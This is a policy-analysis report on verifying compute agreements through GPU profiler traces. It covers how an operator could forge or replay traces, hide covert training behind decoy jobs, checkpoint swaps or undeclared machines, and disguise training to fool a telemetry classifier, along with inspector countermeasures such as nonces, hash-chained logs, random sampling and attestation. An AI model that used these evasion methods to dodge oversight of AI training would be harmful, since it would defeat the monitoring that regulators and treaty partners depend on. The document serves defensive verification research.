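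PyTorch includes a test device called OpenReg, a software imitation of an accelerator that shows chip makers how to connect their hardware. It can produce a valid trace file without a GPU, but the file lacks the kernel records an inspector wants to see. According to PyTorch, the older of its two profiling methods records timings for operations and can export them as a trace file. The newer method is meant for kernel-level tracing, but in the OpenReg example it records only the start and end of the session and leaves chip makers to add kernel records. A forger using OpenReg would therefore still have to invent every kernel record.

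Whatever tool the operator uses, simulated kernels consume no power and produce no answers. Inspectors can exploit the missing answers by asking questions.

### Requests that the operator could not foresee

The standard defence against replay is a nonce, a fresh random value that the inspector chooses and that must appear in the evidence. A recording made before the inspector chose the value cannot contain it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how NVIDIA uses nonces when a GPU attests to its configuration. The party checking the GPU sends a random number of at least 128 bits, and the GPU includes it in a signed report. NVIDIA's verification service stores the number for 24 hours and rejects any request that reuses it for the same GPU.

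This works because the signature ties the number to the report. A trace file has no such signature, though the chip's hardware may or may not be able to provide one, so the operator could add the inspector's number to an old file in a text editor. To serve as a nonce for a trace, the number has to change the work that the GPU does.

Requests chosen by the inspector have this effect. Suppose the inspector sends the example server a prompt of 6,137 tokens and asks for exactly 412 tokens in reply. If the server is otherwise idle and reads prompts in pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, as in Guhathakurta and colleagues' standard setup, the trace should show these events just after the request arrives:

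- Three prefill passes, with arrays of 2,048, 2,048 and 2,041 rows. Together they take at least 0.10 s, or about 0.25 s at 40% of the chip's peak.
- About 0.8 GB of key-value cache for the prompt.
- 411 decode steps, because the last prefill pass already produces the first token.

If prompt lengths range up to 8,192 tokens and answer lengths up to 1,024, one request has about 8.4 million length combinations. Six requests have more combinations than a 128-bit nonce has values, so the operator cannot have stored a matching trace.

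The test depends on how much detail the trace records. Without array shapes, the inspector has to infer a prompt's length from its prefill time, and with 5% timing variation a 6,100-token prompt looks the same as a 6,000-token one. On a busy server, one request's decode steps are also hard to separate from those of other requests. vLLM rounds each batch up to a prepared size, so going from 40 requests to 41 doesn't change the size of the decode kernels. The inspector should require array shapes and send enough requests at once to push the batch past the next prepared size.

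### Lessons from control engineering

Engineers who protect factories and power plants have studied replay attacks for years, partly because of Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop during the attack, so the plant's monitoring systems showed nothing unusual.

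In 2009, the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed this kind of attack. A monitoring system usually compares sensor readings with the values it expects, so a recording of normal operation passes. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands that control the plant. Genuine readings respond to the signal, but an old recording cannot, because the attacker made it before the signal was chosen. The added signal makes the plant run slightly less efficiently.

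An inspector can also test whether a trace is current without identifying individual requests. In every 10-second interval, the inspector flips a coin and sends a burst of requests only if it lands heads. In a current trace, the GPU does more work on average in the heads intervals than in the tails intervals, while in an old trace the two averages differ only by chance. If a burst adds k times the usual standard deviation of work per interval, the expected difference between the averages after n intervals is about k√n/2 standard errors. With k = 1, it reaches five standard errors after 100 intervals, or about 17 minutes. Bursts a fifth as large take 2,500 intervals, or about seven hours. The method needs only the total work per interval, so it also works with an independent power meter.

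The comparison with a plant has a limit. Stuxnet deceived the people who ran the plant, and Mo and Sinopoli assumed that the attacker did not know the random signal. In an inspection, the operator is the attacker and receives the inspector's requests on its own servers.

### An operator who simulates the inspector's requests

Once the requests arrive, an operator can feed them to a simulator or emulator and obtain a trace with the right sizes and times. Fresh requests rule out stored traces but not simulated ones. Revati runs 5 to 17 times faster than real serving, and BLIS about 200 times faster, so a short deadline helps only against slower methods such as Maya, which took about 17 minutes per configuration for a job on 32 GPUs.

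The inspector also receives answers, however, and can check them by running the same prompts on trusted hardware (re-execution). An emulator returns made-up tokens, so the operator has to run the declared model on a real GPU to answer properly. If the operator knows which requests come from the inspector, it needs only a few real GPUs to answer them and can simulate the traces of all other requests.

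To guard against old or simulated traces, the inspector can send requests through ordinary customer accounts and identify them only after the operator has submitted its traces. Suppose the service spreads requests evenly over its GPUs, but the operator serves all customers on 90% of them and simulates traces for the other 10%. In an honest service, the chance that none of the inspector's 300 requests would reach that 10% is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Real services spread requests unevenly, often sending similar prompts to the same GPU, so the inspector has to know the routing rules and should vary the prompts.

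The operator could respond by moving some real requests from the genuine traces into the simulated ones. It would then have to edit the genuine traces as well, and the same work would be spread over more GPUs. In the earlier example, 300 GPUs do the work that the traces attribute to 1,000. Each trace would show a GPU busy about 30% of the time, while 700 of the GPUs are drawing the power of a training run.

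### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log reveals any later change to its entries. In the simplest version, each entry has a hash that depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the new record and H is the hash function. Changing an old record changes its hash and every hash after it. The inspector has to hold a recent hash, because an operator who kept all of them could recompute the whole chain. If the operator sends one 32-byte hash per GPU every minute, the inspector receives about 46 KB per GPU per day while the traces stay with the operator.

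With such a log, the operator can't wait to learn which hours the inspector will examine and then forge only those. Suppose the operator has forged a fraction f of its recorded hours, the inspector picks m hours at random, and the checks detect a forged hour with probability p. The operator escapes detection with probability (1 − fp)ᵐ. If a tenth of the hours are forged, the checks detect a forged hour half the time, and the inspector examines 100 hours, this probability is about 0.6%.

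The log protects records only against changes made after the operator writes them. If the operator feeds simulated records into the log, the hashes will still match. They will also match if a modified driver reports false times, because the driver changes the records before they reach the log.

Combining the hash of a log with inspector-chosen requests limits when the records could have been made, because records that reflect a request must have been produced after it was sent and before they were hashed. If the inspector sends requests at 10:00 and receives the hash at 10:05, the operator had five minutes to produce any records that reflect those requests. That is too short to edit a large job's traces by hand, but long enough to run an emulator prepared in advance.

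An agreement should also let honest operators correct their logs. A bug can make a profiler lose records or assign wrong times, and changing the old entry would look like tampering. The operator should instead add the correction as a new entry and leave the original in place.

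## Can a genuine trace of one job hide another job?

An operator doesn't have to falsify a trace if it can choose which job to profile. It can run a permitted workload, such as serving a chatbot, as a decoy and hand over the trace of that job while the forbidden training runs somewhere else. Every kernel in the trace ran at the recorded time and speed, so the trace passes all seven consistency relations. It would also match the compiled code, the request logs and the customers' own records.

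A trace is evidence about only one program, on the GPUs that program used, while the profiler was on. The operator lies about coverage by presenting the trace as evidence that no forbidden work ran anywhere. Training could go unrecorded if it ran in another program on the same GPU, on other GPUs at the site, on machines the inspector doesn't know about, or at another time.

### Another program on the same GPU

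NVIDIA describes CUPTI's trace as a record of one application's activity, and a second program on the same GPU does not appear in it. Programs commonly share a GPU. By default the driver lets them take turns in short time slices, and an operator can also split an H100 into as many as seven partitions, each with its own share of the memory and processors.

Memory limits what an operator can hide this way. The example server with 32 long requests takes 50 GB and the compact training setup takes 64 GB, so they don't fit together on an 80 GB chip. Even with a single long request, the total would be 81 GB. The operator would need a smaller decoy, such as a 1-billion-parameter model (2 GB), or a smaller training job. A LoRA job with its own copy of the 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for the weights and a few more GB for everything else, so it could run beside the server with all 32 requests.

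The hidden program also takes time from the decoy. If training gets half of the GPU's time, a decode step that should take 15 ms takes about 30 ms, and the server produces 64,000 tokens a minute instead of 128,000. An inspector with a reference recording would notice the slowdown. The evidence is weaker if the operator has few customers and trains only in the pauses between their requests. The decoy's trace then shows gaps in its streams, and a gap looks the same whether the GPU was idle or running another program's kernels.

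Tools that observe the whole GPU can help reveal a hidden job. NVML reports the total memory in use and lists the programs that hold it, so if the trace accounts for 50 GB and NVML reports 70 GB, the inspector can ask the operator to explain the other 20 GB. CUPTI can also sample the program counter, recording at regular intervals which instruction the GPU's threads have reached. NVIDIA describes this sampling as device-wide, but an inspector would have to test whether it picks up kernels from a second program. The original sampling interface forces kernels to run one at a time, which slows the job and changes its behaviour, but a newer one, available since CUDA 11.3, does not.

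But all of these readings pass through the operator's driver, and an administrator can hide a program from the list of running programs, as some malware does. The agreement could require the operator to load the profiler into every CUDA program on the server, but the operator starts the programs and could start one without it. Measurements from outside the host are harder to evade. Examples are the supply-current readings that Kimpson used to detect time-shared training, and tests of whether the rest of the GPU is idle and its memory free.

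### Other GPUs at the site

If the operator moves the training to another server, the training no longer affects the decoy's trace. An operator who has 1,000 GPUs and may choose which ones to show the inspector could serve customers on ten of them and train on the other 990. The inspector should therefore choose the GPUs at random.

Suppose a share f of the GPUs on the inspector's list are doing covert work. The inspector picks one at random and demands a trace of everything that runs on it. The chance of picking an innocent GPU is 1 − f, and the chance that k independent picks are all innocent is (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one covert GPU is therefore

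1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

To make this 95%, k has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 3/f when f is small.

If the operator replaces the covert job with a decoy before the trace begins, the pick reveals nothing. If this happens with probability s, only a share f(1 − s) of picks reveal covert work, so f(1 − s) replaces f in the formula. The last column of the table uses s = 0.9.

| Covert share of GPUs | Picks for 95% detection | Picks if the operator swaps in time 90% of the time |
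|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |

If 1% of the GPUs are covert, the number the inspector needs to pick depends little on the size of the site. The inspector never picks the same GPU twice, so 258 picks are enough at a site with 1,000 GPUs, and at most 299 are needed at a site with 100,000.

These numbers depend on three assumptions:

- **The inspector picks at random from all the GPUs.** An operator may have honest reasons to close some rooms to visitors, such as a customer's military work, and those rooms are where a covert job would go.
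- **The operator gets no warning,** beyond what the last column allows for.
- **The list includes every chip.** The formula says nothing about GPUs that are missing from it.

The inspector also has to know that a trace came from the GPU they picked, because the operator could profile a different one and write the chosen GPU's identifier into the file. An inspector standing at the server could guard against this by sending it requests and checking that its power draw rises when they arrive.

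The smallest covert share that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose it bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the United States once required developers to report, and a site has 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate. If 5% of the GPUs train in secret, they need about 585 days to reach the limit, and the inspector has to make 59 picks in that time, or one every ten days. If only 1% train in secret, the inspector needs 299 picks but has eight years to make them. The rate is still one pick every ten days, because a smaller share is harder to find but takes proportionally longer to finish its run. If the operator swaps in time on 90% of picks, the inspector needs about one pick a day.

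At that rate, the inspector might find the run only as it finishes. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a policy paper on checking whether AI controls a weapon, borrows a stricter standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Nitze wanted inspections to reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. To find the covert run in its first tenth, the inspector would need ten times as many picks, still only ten a day against the operator that usually swaps in time. Under a rule that covered runs a hundred times smaller, as some fine-tuning runs are, the inspector would need a hundred times as many picks.

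Mittelsteadt assumes that an actor with enough will and resources can find a way to deceive inspectors, but argues that verification still discourages cheating if the cheater can't be sure of escaping detection. Inspectors can create that uncertainty with little effort by picking GPUs at random. An operator with 5% of its GPUs on covert work would face about a 40% chance of being caught each time an inspector picked ten.

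### Swapping jobs when an inspector calls

An operator with a few minutes' warning can stop the training, start a decoy on the same GPUs and resume training once the inspector has finished. Engineers have good reasons to build tools that stop and resume jobs, such as recovering from crashes and moving programs between machines.

*CRIUgpu* (2025) describes one such tool, which adds GPU support to CRIU, a widely used tool for saving and restoring running Linux programs. To save a program, it blocks the program's CUDA calls, waits for work in progress to end and freezes the rest of the program. The driver then copies the GPU's memory into the host's memory and releases the GPU, and the tool writes everything to disk. Restoring reverses these steps, and the program needs no changes. The table gives the measured times for a job training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the running example's size, on an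 H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

| | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory in use | 54 GB | 54 GB |
| Saving the job | 77 s | 146 s |
| Restoring the job | 39 s | 99 s |

To swap, the operator saves the training job and restores a decoy that it saved earlier. On an H100, this takes 116 seconds if the decoy takes as long to restore as the training job did, and swapping back takes about another two minutes. A daily 10-minute inspection then takes 14 of the day's 1,440 minutes away from training, or about 1%, so a 100-day run would take 101 days. On A100s, where each swap takes about four minutes, the loss is 1.25%. If the inspector came for 10 minutes every hour, an operator on H100s would lose 23% of its training time.

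An operator that expects inspections could swap much faster by keeping the saved state in the host's memory instead of writing it to disk, which took 47 of the 77 seconds. The link between an H100 and its host is rated at about 64 GB/s in each direction, so the 54 GB could cross it in under a second. Existing software is far slower, but a well-funded operator could write something faster.

*ParallelGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that saves and restores GPU programs while they keep running. A program may change its data during the copying, and the operating system can't see which parts of the GPU's memory a kernel uses, so the system predicts this for each kernel as the program runs. Huang, Wei and colleagues report performance orders of magnitude better than that of earlier tools of the same kind, including for moving a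 running program to another GPU. For an evader, moving the job is better than pausing it, because the covert program can leave the GPU that the inspector picked and continue on a spare one.

The operator can also kill the training job. Training programs routinely save their weights and optimizer state in case of a crash. If they save every hour, the operator loses 30 minutes of work on average. The 10-minute inspection and a two-minute restart bring the total to 42 minutes, or about 3% of the day.

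Large jobs are harder to swap. *CRIUgpu* works only within one server, and the driver tool it relied on could not yet save programs that use NCCL, as most large training jobs do. Restoring a program also requires the same number and type of GPUs, in the same order. An operator that trains on thousands of GPUs would have to rely on the training program's own checkpoints and restart all the servers together. There appear to be no published times for a swap on that scale.

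A short deadline therefore gives limited protection. If the inspector demands a trace within one minute, an operator who swaps jobs at the speed measured in *CRIUgpu* can't finish in time, but one who has stored the decoy in host memory probably can. Predictable inspection hours give even less protection. If inspectors come only between nine and five on weekdays, the operator can train undisturbed for the other 128 hours a week, or 76% of the time.

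The 598 picks for a 5% covert share assume that each covert GPU escapes independently. The table does not show what happens when one phone call from the front gate lets the whole site swap jobs at once. If that happens on nine visits out of ten, an inspector who makes all 598 picks on a single visit has only a 10% chance of finding covert work. Even if every unwarned visit succeeds, the inspector needs 29 visits for a 95% chance of finding any. Many small checks at random times therefore work better than a few large ones.

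The inspector can avoid giving any warning by requesting a trace from the past. If the operator keeps the tamper-evident logs described earlier, the inspector can pick a GPU and an hour that has already passed, when it is too late to swap in a decoy job. Because a decoy would no longer be enough, the operator would have to submit a stored, simulated or edited trace for each covert GPU at all times.

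The swap may also be visible. If thousands of GPUs pause within a minute of the inspector's request, the site's power draw drops and then settles into a different pattern, which an independent meter would record. A single dip could have an innocent cause, so the inspector would look for dips that repeatedly follow requests.

### Machines that are not on the list

Random picks cannot find a GPU that the operator has not declared. An operator with a second, undeclared building can hide work from the traces without swaps or decoys, because every trace from the declared site is true and complete. The inspector therefore needs a list of chips from a source other than the operator, such as the manufacturer's sales records, and has to check that each chip is at its listed location. A US criminal case concerns an alleged attempt to defeat that kind of check with physical decoys.

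In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with NVIDIA GPUs, with conspiring to divert servers to China without the required licences. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which notes that the charges are only allegations, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 as the supposed final user, while the defendants and their partners had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China.

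The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that didn't work, in a rented warehouse for an August 2025 audit, to convince the manufacturer's compliance team that the real servers were still in the region. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Department of Commerce inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

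*How prosecutors allege* reports that the indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space. According to the Californian broadcaster KION, the indictment also alleges that one auditor received photos and videos of the staged servers while being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense.

One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He did so under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty,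 and Ruei-Tsang Chang had not appeared in court by then. No court has yet tested the case against either of them. Liaw's trial, first planned for November 2026, is now set for March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Super Micro is not a defendant, and says its own inquiry found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating the company (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

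The case is relevant to the inspector's list of chips because, if the allegations are true, people with a large financial interest built thousands of objects to pass a count, and serial numbers on stickers did little to stop them. But the auditors allegedly saw boxes, labels and photographs rather than profiler traces, so the case is no evidence about how easily someone could forge GPU records or how well an inspector would detect the forgery. It also doesn't show how often such schemes succeed, because the successful ones don't reach a court.

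Simple software evidence would have made this deception much harder. A replica without a working GPU cannot run a program or produce a trace. If nine in ten servers in a warehouse were replicas, an inspector who switched on three at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would first have to disconnect each server from outside networks, because a cheap computer hidden in a replica could forward the inspector's requests to a real GPU elsewhere. The inspector would still have to compare the number of working machines with the number sold, because testing the servers that are present cannot show whether others have already left the country.

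Prosecutors in Taiwan describe a similar weakness in a separate case. They charged eight people in August 2026 over the sale of 130 advanced AI servers, some of which allegedly went to customers in mainland China, according to the UDN news report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. Staff from NVIDIA and Super Micro had visited the data center in September 2025. Prosecutors say that the buyer had presented a price quotation as its lease and that the space could not support 130 such servers. A manager at NVIDIA's Taiwan branch allegedly knew this and hid it from the company's reviewers. At least one defendant, a project manager at the data-center company, denies the charges.

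Servers of this type draw roughly 14 kW each, so 130 of them need nearly 2 MW. An inspector could have compared that number with the capacity of the room's electrical supply instead of relying on the lease. The scheme was instead exposed when the sellers tried to export the last 56 servers through Japan. Customs officials demanded a permit, and the application contained false documents that gave the sellers away.

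### How many people would have to know

Secrets are harder to keep when more people share them, and the two cases give a rough idea of how many people can be involved. The American indictment describes three defendants, a second broker, several executives at the buyer and a cooperative auditor, or at least seven people. Others made the replicas or moved the boxes, perhaps without knowing why. The Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people.

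No one seems to have published similar estimates for covert AI training. We made the estimates in the table by listing the jobs that each method requires. They include only the people who must know that the inspector is being deceived. A large training run may involve dozens of engineers, but most of them needn't know what the operator has declared.

| Where the training runs | People who must know | Who they are |
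|---|---|---|
| Another program on the same GPU | 2 to 5 | An administrator, the person running the training, a manager |
| Other GPUs at the site | 5 to 20 | Also the staff who assign jobs to GPUs and those who meet the inspectors |
| The same GPUs, with swaps | 10 to 30 | Also a team on call at all hours to carry out the swaps |
| Undeclared machines | 20 to more than 100 | Also buyers, builders, electricity suppliers and guards |

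The risk of a leak follows the same formula as the random picks. If each of n people independently has a probability p of informing someone outside within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an invented p of 2%, that chance is 15% for eight people, 45% for 30 and 87% for 100. The true value of p could be much lower in a state that punishes informants severely, or higher if the agreement offers them protection and a reward. People in one team tend to share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not fully independent.

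An informant can tell inspectors about a building that appears on no list, which neither a trace nor a random sample could reveal. To act on such a tip, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites before the operator can move the machines.

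## Would secure hardware on the chip make the trace trustworthy?

The operator can forge a trace because its own software handles every record, but it should not control the secret key that NVIDIA builds into each GPU. If such a key signed the trace before the operator could reach it, any later edit would invalidate the signature. Today's GPUs sign only a report on their own configuration. A protected machine could in principle sign the trace, but NVIDIA restricts profiling in the mode this would require.

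### How a GPU attests to its configuration

NVIDIA has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip. Attestation works in five steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for it.
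2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it and stores measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and of important settings.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for this second key.
4. On request, the GPU returns a report of 64 measurements signed with the attestation key, along with the versions of its driver and firmware.
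5. The party checking the report verifies the signature and follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It then asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked and compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for those versions.

The third step ties the key to the firmware, because a GPU that starts with different firmware derives a different attestation key.

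NVIDIA's checking software can run on the server, but the inspector should not rely on that, because an operator could make its own server display a successful result. The inspector needs to send a nonce, receive the signed report and check it on their own computer.

If every check succeeds, the inspector knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU has just responded, which firmware and driver it uses, and whether confidential computing is on. The report does not list the kernels that ran. A GPU that finished a forbidden training run an hour ago can return the same measurements as one that has served customers all day.

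The inspector also has to trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. That could be awkward in an agreement between the United States and China, since Chinese inspectors at an American data center would depend on a company subject to American law.

### Putting the profiler in a protected machine

Confidential computing protects a running program as well as the chip. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's processor encrypts so the host's administrators cannot read or change it. The server needs a processor with Intel's or AMD's version of the technology. Data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU, and each message depends on a counter, so the GPU rejects old messages that someone resends.

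The GPU also blocks most of the host's direct access when confidential computing is on. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses through which an H100 exposes its control registers to the host. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% with confidential computing off to 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on, and nearly all the others then returned zero.

The designers mainly had rented servers in mind, where a customer's program has to be protected from the cloud company. In an inspection, the operator has both roles, since it owns the server, administers the virtual machine and chooses the profiler that runs there. Shielding the virtual machine from the host doesn't stop the operator from forging a trace inside it.

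The two sides would therefore have to agree on the contents of the virtual machine in advance. The arrangement could work as follows:

- They examine and approve an image, a complete copy of the operating system, driver, CUPTI and collecting tool. The image gives the operator no way to log in and change these parts.
- When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the image and signs a report with the result.
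- The collecting tool creates a signing key inside the encrypted memory. The processor's report includes a hash of the matching public key and the inspector's nonce.
- The tool checks the GPU's own attestation report and signs each block of trace records before it leaves the virtual machine.

The inspector could then tell that the records came from the approved tool and a genuine GPU. No published system appears to do this for GPU traces. The table shows how such a system would affect the four ways of deceiving an inspector, assuming the hardware and approved software have no flaws.

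| Deception | Effect of the protected profiler |
|---|---|
| Editing records | Prevents it, because the operator cannot reach the records before the tool signs them |
| Renaming kernels | Does not prevent it, because the operator still writes the program and the tool would sign the false names |
| Stored or simulated trace | Prevents it, because the tool takes its records from a real GPU after receiving the nonce |
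| Decoy job | Prevents covert work beside the decoy on the same GPU, but not on other machines |

The last row depends on how the mode assigns GPUs. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so a program outside that machine can't share it. The operator's program inside the machine could still start a second job, but the approved tool could record every program running there.

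An inspector could also detect job swapping. To lend the GPU to another virtual machine, the operator has to reset it, which destroys the encryption keys and wipes the protected memory. The signed log would stop and a new one would start later. An inspector who requires continuous logs would notice the gap, but honest operators also restart servers and would need a way to explain the gaps that result.

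### What attestation leaves out

Suppose the operator from the earlier example has 1,000 GPUs, serves customers on 300 and trains on the other 700. If it attests only the 300, every report is true and the inspector learns nothing about the training.

The inspector could require all 1,000 chips to attest at the same moment. Each chip has its own identity key, so one GPU can't answer for another. This makes attestation a much better way to count chips than reading the serial numbers on stickers. But, as with the replica servers, a GPU in another building could answer over a network, so the signature doesn't show where the chip is. Attestation also can't reveal chips missing from the inspector's list.

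Requiring every GPU to run in confidential mode would burden honest operators. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list two forms of the mode for the H100. The first gives each virtual machine one GPU and rules out direct communication between GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB in 16-bit precision, which is too much for one H100. The second form puts eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but works only in one air-cooled server design. Neither supports GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through host memory, so jobs that span many servers would slow down.

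This slowdown would also make covert training harder. If the encrypted link between a GPU and its host carries 4 GB/s, the GPU needs about 8 seconds to send the example model's 16 GB of gradients and receive the sums, compared with 2.0 seconds for the training step itself. An operator could reduce the traffic by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often. The slow link would hardly affect LoRA fine-tuning, whose 71 MB of gradients would take about 0.04 seconds to exchange.

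### The conflict with profiling

Confidential computing is meant to keep secrets, and a profiler reveals what a program is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker could infer a device's behavior from its performance counters, which measure activity inside kernels. NVIDIA therefore disables the counters when confidential computing is fully on. Developers still need to tune their programs, so the H100 and Blackwell chips have a developer-tools mode that keeps the encryption but makes the counters available.

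The attestation report shows whether a GPU is in developer-tools mode, and NVIDIA says that GPUs in this mode fail attestation. That rule makes sense for a customer who wants secrecy, but an inspection agreement could in principle accept a signed report from a GPU in this mode, since the encryption is still on and the report shows the mode. The two sides would first have to establish what else the mode unlocks, and the operator's customers would lose some privacy.

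A trace of when kernels start and end needs less than the counters do, so it might still work when they are disabled. NVIDIA's documents are hard to reconcile on this point. According to an error code description in NVIDIA's *CUPTI Result Codes*, neither profiling nor tracing is allowed when confidential computing is enabled. Yet in CUDA 12.9, NVIDIA added the record of encryption-key changes mentioned earlier, which would be pointless if nobody could trace a program in a confidential mode.

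One explanation is that NVIDIA meant the record for developer-tools mode. Another is that the error applies only to some kinds of tracing or some versions. The table summarizes the information in NVIDIA's documents.

| Mode | Performance counters | Tracing with CUPTI | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 or Blackwell GPU per virtual machine | Disabled | Unclear | Can pass |
| Eight H100s in one virtual machine | Unavailable to profiling tools | Probably unavailable, since NVIDIA lists profiling tools as unsupported | Can pass |
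| Developer-tools mode | Available | Probably available | Fails |

Two other restrictions suggest that an inspector should not count on tracing in the attested modes. NVIDIA's release notes list the CUDA function that measures the time between two events as unsupported there, but say a later release might enable it. Blackwell's hardware timestamps are also unsupported in confidential mode. Someone with an attested H100 could find out in an afternoon whether tracing works in a given software version by starting a CUDA program and trying to trace it.

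Later releases have made protected machines easier to use but have not clearly resolved the conflict. NVIDIA has made the first general release of a design for confidential containers, which packages GPU programs to run in attested virtual machines. An agreed profiler could use the same packaging, but NVIDIA presents the design as a way to protect a company's models and data on servers the company does not trust. NVIDIA says that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. This would allow much larger jobs, but NVIDIA does not appear to have said whether CUPTI can trace them.

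### Using coarse readings instead

If an inspector can't get a protected trace, signed power and temperature readings might be a substitute. They reveal less about the operator's program, and there are far fewer of them. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether such readings are enough to recognize training.

They used nine readings that NVML provides on every recent NVIDIA GPU: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host. They collected these once a second over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the Blackwell B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and graphics. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised the training as something else.

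Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 decision trees. Its inputs are 166 statistics for each short window of readings, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. The patterns over time matter because averages can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 inference and other non-training setups, and 101 of them did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does.

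The main results use 30-second windows. Rahman and Tajdari grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All workloads, tested on runs the classifier had not seen | 98.2% accuracy |
| A GPU model that the classifier had not seen | At least 99.4% accuracy |
| Unseen disguises, made without inside knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% detected on average |
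| Unseen disguises of training on several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% detected |
| Unseen disguises, made with knowledge of the classifier | 43% to 87% detected |
| Disguises included in the classifier's training data | 100% detected |

The classifier's accuracy is high, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms at a large site. It mistook other work for training in 3.06% of windows. If ten of 1,000 GPUs were secretly training, the classifier would flag nearly all ten in one 30-second window, along with about 30 others. Only a quarter of the flagged GPUs would be training. Combining many windows removes random errors, but it does not help if the classifier misclassifies a particular legitimate program every time.

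Production servers may well run such programs. Rahman and Tajdari did not test servers that answer many users at once, as commercial AI data centers ordinarily do. They tested only single servers with up to eight GPUs, and trained models of at most 70 billion parameters. They wrote all the disguises in PyTorch, so an operator with custom kernels might disguise work better. The results on several GPUs are encouraging for rules about large training runs, since traffic between GPUs gives the classifier more to recognize. But jobs across many servers use different links, so they might not look the same to the classifier.

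### If the operator knows the detector

The range of 43% to 87% comes from the last of five rounds in which Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the disguises and the classifier. In that round, the person making the disguise could study the existing classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing its classifier.

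In an agreement between states that distrust each other, however, the operator would not need to steal the detector's code. The inspected state would want to examine the detector before accepting its results, because a secret detector could produce false accusations or collect more information than the agreement allows. Both sides would therefore have the code, and the operator could test a disguise on its own copy before using it. Because the operator would normally know how the detector works, the lowest row of detection rates is more relevant than the 98.2%.

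There is little evidence on informed operators. The 43% is an average over three variants of LoRA training, and the 87% over eight variants of training the full model. Rahman and Tajdari report that the classifier detected all of these disguises once its training data included examples of them. But if the agreement also requires the inspector to share each new version of the classifier, the operator can respond again, and nobody knows who would eventually win. Rahman and Tajdari recommend testing more rounds.

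They also argue that disguises slow training too much for an evader to use them on the largest models. This is plausible, since a GPU that spends most of its time on harmless work has little left for training. However, they left measuring the slowdown to future work. A government that wants a model for military reasons might accept a slowdown that a company would not. It might also need only a short fine-tuning run, where even a tenfold slowdown could be tolerable.

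Even if the detector is public, the inspector can keep secret which GPUs and times it will examine until the operator has committed to the readings, as with the tamper-evident logs. This does not help against a disguise that works at all times.

### What the hardware would have to sign

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. Against an operator, that requires a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip or server to help enforce or verify rules. Rahman and Tajdari name three missing parts:

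- The monitor needs a protected way to read the sensors, so that altered driver software cannot change the values first. The read path could run through signed firmware or an isolated area of the chip.
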